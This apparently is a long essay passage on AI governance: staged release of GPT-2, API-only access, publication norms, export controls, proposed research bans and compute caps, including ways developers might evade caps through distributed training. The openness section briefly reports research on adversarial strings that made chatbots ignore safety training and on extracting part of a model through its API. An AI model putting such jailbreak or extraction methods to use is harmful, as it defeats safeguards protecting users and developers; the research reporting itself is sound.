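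Grants also have little influence on a company that expects to earn billions from a more capable model. Differential development can increase funding for safety research, which seems worthwhile anyway, but it does little to keep new methods from spreading.

### GPT-2 as a test of staged release

In a staged release, a developer publishes a system in steps and looks for harm before each next step. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. In February it published the smallest of four versions and a paper on the method, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

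| Version of GPT-2 | Weights published by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 124 million weights | February 2019 |
| 355 million weights | May 2019 |
| 774 million weights | August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion weights | November 2019 |

Others copied the largest version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had trained a copy and would publish it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complains at length about Google's confusing documentation and error messages. He decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers, according to OpenAI's account of the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

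A team at Brown University published its copy of GPT-2 in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling did the work. The computation would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it for free. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its training text and did not answer the students' questions, so they collected their own text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They took most of the code and training settings from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington had built to study fake news. The copy predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most tests.

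The students did not have to repeat the research, because OpenAI had published the idea and the Grover team had published a recipe. They saved no money on computation, since Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's own training run had cost slightly less than theirs. By withholding the weights, OpenAI made others pay for a training run, which a university could easily afford in 2019.

In August, OpenAI had written that coordination among laboratories was "difficult, but possible", since several could train a full-size model but none had released one. The Brown team released theirs within days. Solaiman and colleagues later acknowledged that OpenAI could no longer rely on "security through obscurity", because it had already described the model and published smaller versions. They found minimal evidence of misuse. On the forums they monitored, people who talked about misusing GPT-2 showed little technical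 skill and talked about it less once the press lost interest. The researchers could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or medium skills.

Staged release therefore gained about six months. It is harder to say whether anyone benefited, because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. OpenAI did use the time to let four universities and institutes study misuse, detection and bias, and a few other developers became more cautious about their own releases. Before the announcement, OpenAI could not tell how soon others would build something similar, and afterwards it mostly failed to find out how far they had got in copying GPT-2. A developer needs this information to decide whether a delay is worth the trouble.

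Leaks can shorten a staged release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Each additional tester makes a leak more likely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose the early testers, who could then criticise a model without fear of losing access. This wouldn't make the weights less likely to leak.

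### Access through an interface only

In 2020, OpenAI published how it built GPT-3 but kept the weights on its own computers. Customers sent text over the internet and received the model's answers. The company could watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the weights.

Meta released an open copy of GPT-3 almost two years after the original, whereas an open copy of GPT-2 took six months. GPT-3 had cost about a hundred times as much to train, which probably explains much of the difference. But by the end of 2021, AI21, DeepMind and a partnership of Microsoft and Nvidia had announced models at least as large, and they kept their weights private too. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights held up everyone who depended on a free download, but it did not stop rich competitors from building similar models.

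An interface also lets others copy some of a model's ability through distillation, and occasionally it reveals part of the network itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, which also gave them the width of the networks. The last layer is only a small part of a model, and OpenAI changed its interface in response to the attack.

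### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Defenders of the GPT-2 copies borrowed an argument from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public soon after. The maker can often fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, and attackers might have found the flaw anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when this argument also works for AI.

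How much a publication helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Let a be the chance that the attacker can use a method after publication, and d the chance that they would have obtained it anyway. Publication raises that chance by a − d. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Potential misuser | Without publication (d) | With publication (a) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
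| Hobbyist | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| Well-funded small company | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| National laboratory | 85% | 95% | 10 points |

The small company gains the most because it can apply the method but probably couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability, and which groups fall in it depends on what the developer publishes. A deep insight helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who can't pay for training.

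Defenders also have to be able to act on the information. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of its locks. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building by hand. Publishing a centrifuge design in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear weapons but not bomb shelters. Attacks that use AI often exploit habits that are just as hard to change. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't simply stop recognising one another by voice.

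Detection programs help somewhat, but attackers can adapt to them. The Grover team found that if an attacker discarded the fake articles a detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest until the team retrained it on them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so their conclusion is not a general argument for secrecy.

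The stepping-stone argument is mostly about carelessness, and Shevlane and Dafoe adapt their analysis to that case in an appendix. They replace the attacker with a developer who uses the method negligently, and the remedy may be to fix the technology before publishing it. That works for a text generator that produces insults, but less well for a more efficient training method, which has no defect to fix and is dangerous because of what someone may build with it.

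Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A small calculation shows why the two lines of reasoning lead to such different answers. Suppose ten groups are looking for a method, and each needs five years on average to find it. If discoveries arrive at random and m of the groups would publish, the method becomes public after 5/m years on average.

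| Groups that would publish | Average wait until the method is public |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months |
| 9 | 6.7 months |
| 5 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 5 years |

The first of the ten groups to stop publishing delays the method by three weeks, and the ninth adds another two and a half years. While few groups have stopped, each can truthfully say that its own restraint hardly matters, although the method would stay unpublished if all ten stopped. The calculation ignores leaks and staff who change jobs, which shorten the longer delays most.

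### Review before publication

Researchers could also let others decide what to publish. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe proposals for university boards that would review AI research much as ethics boards review medical experiments. A board could order supervision, limit funding or ban a project. The American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that could forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed proposal Sotala and Yampolskiy found was Grant Wilson's, which recommended an international treaty requiring states to regulate or temporarily prohibit research once experts agreed on a "reasonable level of concern". The treaty would also set up oversight of scientific publications.

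Review would work only if reviewers could recognise a dangerous method. A board that read the transformer paper in 2017 would have seen a faster translation program. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, similarly object that nobody has drawn a clear line between narrow AI and AGI. Researchers who consider the rules foolish might also follow their wording but ignore their purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favour regulation, mainly because they consider an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

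In early 1939, Leo Szilard saw that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible and asked fellow physicists to stop publishing on it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and reported that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard and others then published as well. In 1940, with Europe at war, the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which held back sensitive ones. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors could still get credit after the war.

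Withholding fission research probably hindered Germany a little. Enrico Fermi and a colleague had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the result. In 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since German officials also thought pure graphite would cost too much. Secrecy had the opposite effect in the Soviet Union. Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

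A similar agreement would be harder to reach in AI. In 1940, a few dozen physicists who mostly knew one another and feared the same enemy could agree to withhold their results, and their governments soon took over the work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and many work for competing companies or in rival countries.

In 2011, an American advisory board formally reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads in people. In December, the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details that others would need to repeat the experiments. Flu researchers paused such work, at first for 60 days but eventually for about a year. In March 2012, after seeing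 revised manuscripts, the board reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals had published both papers in full by the end of June.

The board had little chance of keeping the details secret for long because it reviewed the work only after the experiments were over, and Fouchier had already described his at a conference. Officials also had no system for giving the details only to the scientists and health authorities who needed them. The review delayed the release of the details by about half a year, much like GPT-2's staged release. A board for AI would have more influence if it reviewed projects before training started, but then it would have to predict the results.

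### Company secrecy and security

Competition has done much more than publication norms to make AI developers secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the network's size and training method, which its GPT-3 paper had included, and cited both competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today.

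Such an embargo probably gives Google's products an advantage for a few months. It does less to keep a capability from others, since the best open models have recently trailed the leading ones by only four months on average. Commercial secrecy can also suppress safety findings. According to the same report, DeepMind held back a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might have looked like an attack on a competitor. The company said it shares security flaws with other developers.

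A model's weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind it. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte. If a company limits outgoing data to a megabyte a second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. An employee, however, can explain the model's main idea to a new employer over lunch. But in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that companies could not yet stop the most capable states from doing so.

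### Export controls and the right to publish

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first American export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

The rule exempted weights that a developer had published. It would therefore have stopped an American company from sending a closed model to a foreign customer, but not from publishing the model's weights. This is partly because American export law generally doesn't control technology that is already public. The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

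In the United States, the First Amendment protects scientific writing, and courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979, the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which the author had pieced together largely from public sources. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the law.

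The government also tried to control cryptography, the science of secret codes, which it classified as a munition until 1996. Phil Zimmermann's publisher got around the rules by printing the source code of his encryption program as a book, which people abroad could scan. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it left room for regulation. The case for giving model weights the same protection seems weaker, because a model can have a trillion of them and people don't read them to learn how it works, as they do with source code.

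Current policy mostly favours openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to publish open models. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may still publish those models if they meet the law's other requirements.

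Developers in several countries continue to release strong models. China's Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Three Swiss institutions went further in September 2025 by releasing Apertus with its training code and a way to rebuild the training data. Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026, according to the *Hindustan Times*. With so many groups publishing, one developer that withholds its work adds little delay, as in the upper rows of the table of ten groups.

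### Banning the research

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban publishing research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. They believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current methods will cause human extinction. They also want to limit computing power, and better methods would gradually undermine that limit.

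Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, turned similar ideas into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit training runs and restrict both the design of better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. An international body would classify such research as either controlled, which means that inspectors monitor it, or prohibited. The treaty would also ban funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

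Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. If the computation needed for training keeps falling threefold a year, which is the usual estimate, people could eventually train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor everybody's computer. Progress can also jump. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of normal progress. They add that an entirely different approach might need far fewer chips than current methods.

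A ban on publication alone would affect followers more than leaders, because a large company could keep improving its methods in private. It might reach strong AI almost as soon as it would without the ban, but with fewer competitors and less outside scrutiny. That is a good reason for Scher and colleagues to include the research itself in a ban, but research is harder to police than publication.

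They think inspectors could do it because, by their estimate, the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would mean about 20 interviews per working day. Interviewing the 70,000 people who attend the main conferences would mean 280 a day. Tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft also provides for auditors in high-risk organisations and a secure way to report accidental discoveries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the draft and lists 28 ways to check compliance, but does not settle which research to prohibit.

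The hardest part is deciding which research to ban. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, if it doesn't advance general abilities. This assumes that officials can tell which narrow projects will produce general methods, but the transformer suggests they often can't. The international body could reclassify a method later, but by then thousands of people might have read about it. If Byrnes is right that strong AI needs one new idea and a gaming PC, officials would have to catch a small group with no unusual equipment.

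Legal precedents make a ban easier to imagine. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act and to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets American agencies bar inventors from disclosing or even using their inventions. Governments have also paid scientists to do other work, as when an international centre found peaceful jobs for Soviet weapons researchers in the 1990s. But nuclear secrecy began when governments controlled most of the research, whereas companies and universities around the world do most AI research.

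Even some early supporters of regulation worry about what a ban might lead to. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give up power. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Clark warns against basing policy on imagined future risks. Scher and colleagues reply that creating superintelligence is the greater danger to freedom, since it could give whoever controls it unrivalled power. Their argument depends on superintelligence being fairly close, and someone who expects it in a century has much less reason to accept a ban.

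### The case for openness

Openness lets people outside the leading companies study safety. Researchers need the weights to examine how a model works internally or to test what happens when someone retrains it. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google. The companies could then defend against them, but attackers also learned the method.

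Companies could give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues report that the agreements took extensive negotiation and that no standard contract suited everyone. Companies might also favor researchers who are friendly to them. Private access seems good enough for a few dangerous models, but it can't replace open models for the thousands of students and small groups who learn by experimenting with them.

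Publishing also increases competition. If only a few companies have powerful AI, they can charge high prices and gain political influence, and the public depends on their judgement. Goertzel and Pitt proposed open-source development as an alternative to regulating strong AI. Bostrom's objection that closer races encourage developers to cut corners still applies to companies near the frontier. It is a weaker objection to publishing an older model, which helps small businesses and researchers but brings hardly anyone closer to the lead.

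Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should look at marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If a model explains how to grow a virus but a textbook does too, the model adds little risk. Many of the misuse studies they examined had not made this comparison, so the evidence was too weak to show how much open models increase most dangers. One exception was sexual images of children, a problem that open image generators had clearly made worse.

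The comparison is sensible, but its results go out of date. In 2024, no open model could cheaply turn security fixes into attacks, but GLM-5.3 now can. Small increases in risk also add up, because developers can't take a release back and each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each raise a risk by 5%, every release looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%.

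Judging a release by its marginal risk also conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's rule that researchers should ignore what others are about to publish. A single company seems right to consider marginal risk, since withholding a model that users can quickly replace achieves almost nothing. A government that sets rules for all developers is in a different position, because its decision determines what the alternatives will be.

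## Can limits on computation do what limits on publication cannot?

Berglas (2012), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, proposed limiting the production of ever more powerful computers so that any AI would lack processing power. He considered this urgent because desktop computers could already understand speech almost as well as people, a task that occupies well over 0.01% of the brain. He therefore guessed that a machine 10,000 times faster would match the whole brain. He hoped that a limit might delay disaster by a few decades or centuries.

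Yet Berglas also thought that AI research was rarely short of hardware. The obstacle was software, and he thought a few clever insights might overcome it, because the genetic difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence might fit into 0.01 megabytes. Anyone who found those insights could then have bought enough ordinary computers to use them. He later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively or otherwise prevent strong AI.

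Restricting hardware has become more practical because leading developers now train on thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Limits on these chips could probably delay the largest training runs by several years. They would do little about small runs, and better methods keep allowing small runs to achieve what used to require large ones.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

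*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control computation more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Anyone can copy a file without taking it from its owner, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over. Officials can count chips and the operations those chips perform. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

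The supply chain is also unusually narrow. According to Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would limit both research and computation, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Two or three companies dominate fast-memory production. China is building its own supply chain, but nobody can set one up quickly or in secret.

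Small groups of chips are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Control is therefore easiest over the companies that can afford the largest runs and hardest over the small later developer in the stepping-stone argument.

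Governments have used two tools so far: thresholds that require large developers to report on their models, and export controls that keep chips from certain buyers. A compute cap, which would forbid training above a certain size, has only been proposed.

### Reporting thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It was the first compute threshold in force, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar threshold, in 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later.

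California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

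Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. No government has justified the threshold it chose, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. The laws also let developers count operations in whatever way suits them. Size is a poor guide to ability too, she notes, since Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights easily outperforms Falcon, an older model with 180 billion.

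Her comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because training a small network can take a lot of compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, training the smaller model took about a fifth as much compute as training Falcon, though it has only about a twentieth as many weights.

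More recent models are better evidence for her view. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 is below the European threshold, although it nearly matches GPT-5, and that GPT-5 may be below the Californian one. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶.

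Defenders reply that a threshold only has to select models for closer review. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That argument was stronger before GPT-5. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls thresholds one tool among many, to be used alongside tests of a model's capabilities. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk.

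Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to catch a certain percentage of new models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. This seems better for reporting rules. But preventing a dangerous model from being built requires a measure that is available before training. Officials can estimate a model's training compute at that stage, but they can test its abilities only after someone has trained it.

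Reporting thresholds also largely miss developers who build on other people's models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Chip export controls

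Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for selling its most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Biden administration wanted to extend licensing to most of the world in 2025, but its successor dropped the plan. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such chips case by case in January 2026, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

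These controls have made computation scarcer in China without stopping Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower connections to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the restrictions on chips were. Smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to a 2025 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.

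Export controls can help preserve a leader's head start. But they have little effect on careless developers in countries that can buy chips freely, and they don't limit how much training any of these developers may do.

### What a compute cap would involve

In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a cap on training compute. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling that governments would "move downward over the coming years" as methods improved, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, similarly proposes an international agency that could lower its limit on computation to offset better algorithms.

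Scher and colleagues worked out a cap in much more detail in their draft treaty of November 2025.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | About a week on 16 H100s |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1, roughly 1.7 × 10²³ on top of V3 |

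The main limit is deliberately lower than the amount of compute leading companies already use, because nobody knows how much would be dangerous and methods will probably improve before a treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. Many have open weights, so officials can't take them back and can only try to prevent large improvements to them. The separate limit on further training is meant to do this.

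To enforce these limits, officials first have to find the chips. Governments would search sales and electricity records, interview people who build data centres, protect whistleblowers, and require owners to report their chips. Within 120 days, owners of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to place them in facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect hardly any private individuals.

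Officials would then track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Moving a chip would require two weeks' notice, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors saw it destroyed.

Checking what the chips are doing is the most technical part. Inspectors would monitor the data centres continuously, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow connections could serve customers but not train large models efficiently. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the code and check that it used only permitted techniques.

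The smallest projects the draft permits could still do a lot with models trained by others. For example, the s1 team trained its $20 reasoning model with roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on exactly 16 H100s. That much computation is about 1/4,000 of the draft's limit on further training, so the project would not need approval.

### How quickly a cap erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability takes F operations to train today, the cap is C, and better methods reduce the operations needed by a factor of r each year. The capability fits under the cap after

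log(F / C) / log r

years. The table shows how long a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take to reach the two limits in the draft.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until it needs no approval (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The 60x rate is probably too pessimistic here, because it partly reflects distillation from existing models, and a cap would prevent anyone from training a much better teacher. Even the 3x rate might be too high, because some of the largest past gains appear only in large training runs. But if nobody could train with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, methods that save computation in smaller runs would become much more valuable, and more people would work on them.

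Lowering the ceiling, as Yudkowsky suggested, keeps the capability out of reach for longer but makes enforcement harder every year. If the ceiling has to fall 3x a year, one that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²² after 4.2 years and 10²⁰ after 8.4. A single gaming chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second could perform 10²⁰ operations in about 12 days. To enforce that limit, officials would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues reject.

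### Would a cap slow the research as well?

Researchers need computers to test new methods, so a cap on computation might also reduce the algorithmic gains that erode it. Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using 36 improvements to pre-training from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

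Many of the improvements took surprisingly little computation. All the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and ran on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same calculation more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, though only briefly.

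Barnett then asked how many of the improvements a cap would have ruled out. Limiting researchers to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to do so in rival countries.

Losing half the improvements could still matter. If each contributed equally and nobody found substitutes, a yearly gain of 3x would fall to √3, or about 1.7x, and a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under a 10²⁴ cap after 8.4 years instead of 4.2. But this cap is far stricter than the one in the draft. Researchers with less computation would also plan their experiments more carefully, or run the same hardware for longer, so Barnett expects his method to overstate the effect.

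The improvements also differ greatly in importance. A cap on computation at GPT-2's level would have allowed the transformer but not DeepMind's Chinchilla study, whose main model alone took almost 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Researchers could have found part of the Chinchilla result with smaller models, but would have had less reason to trust it.

Barnett may underestimate the computation involved. He counts only published experiments, not failed ones, and leaves out much of the later work that showed whether a method held up at scale. He also excludes secret methods and the training that turns a text predictor into a reasoning model. A cap that allows the first experiment might still delay an idea by blocking the final large test.

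Compute use is also rising quickly, by about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that took more than negligible compute. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, with hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might then slow research considerably. But researchers may use more compute simply because they have more, in which case many could do the work with less.

The evidence therefore favours combining a cap on computation with limits on research, as Scher and colleagues do. A cap alone would probably delay strong AI by a few years, and by less if somebody found another method as important as the transformer.

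### Training at many sites

A developer could try to evade a cap by spreading a training run over many small groups of chips. Chips normally have to be close together because they exchange data after every step of training. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. This reduces communication so much that ordinary internet connections may be enough.

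The American company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, at sites on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Each machine held eight H100s, so none by itself would have been large enough to need monitoring. The draft treaty would still have covered the run, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But inspectors would have had to discover that the machines were working together.

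A larger secret run would be much harder. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, assuming Scher and colleagues' figures for speed and no loss from slow connections. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 20 sites of that size a year, and their chips would cost about $10 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 200 sites and about $100 million in chips. Many people would then know about the project, and any of them could report it.

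Memory is another obstacle. In the simplest version of DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model, and training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for about 80 billion weights. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per weight implies a network of about 290 billion weights. A developer could train a smaller network on more text, or divide the model among sites in a more complicated way, but either would waste some computation.

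Spreading out a run therefore seems a realistic way to exceed a cap tenfold, but exceeding it a hundredfold this way seems difficult. Better methods could change that. Scher and colleagues would ban research on decentralised training, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also cites such research as an example of work that could endanger verification.

### More computation after training

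A cap on training does not limit how much computation a developer uses to run the finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that letting a model reason longer or make many attempts could make one trained below a threshold as capable as one trained above it. A limit that accounted for this would have to depend on how people use a model as well as how they trained it, and officials would have to monitor every large user.

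This loophole has limits. A model eventually stops benefiting from extra computation, and raising that ceiling takes research. If someone gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal computation, the model might not be able to use most of it. Running a model this way also takes many chips, and the draft treaty would require large groups of chips to be in monitored facilities.

But monitoring the use of a finished model is harder than detecting a new training run. An inspector would have to tell whether a model writing software for a customer was improving a bank's website or doing prohibited AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic credited Claude with leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. Even if that figure is too high,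 a cap introduced now would probably need some limits on use from the start.

Reinforcement learning also makes slow connections between computers less effective as a limit on training. Most of its computation goes into generating answers, just as it does when a model serves customers, and less goes into changing the weights. Computers with slow connections can therefore do much of the work of training a reasoning model.

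### Who would control the chips?

Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computation could invade privacy, reveal commercial secrets and concentrate power. A government that decides who may use large numbers of chips could favour its friends, keep the best systems for its army, or deny its critics access. They recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls, building verification methods that reveal as little as possible, and reviewing the rules regularly.

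Scher and colleagues consider superintelligence the greater danger to freedom. They expect a private company to build it with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. A cap would prevent that if it also applied to governments. But their draft gives the United States and China vetoes over the international body, so other countries would depend on two governments that already have most of the chips. This seems a real drawback, even if it is smaller than the danger they describe.

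The case for a cap also depends on whether the dangerous model is general or narrow. A narrow model for designing toxins or viruses might need no more computation than AlphaFold did. A cap that leaves ordinary computing alone could not prevent someone from training such a model, and Sastry and colleagues list such models among the limits of their approach.

### Could anyone enforce a cap?

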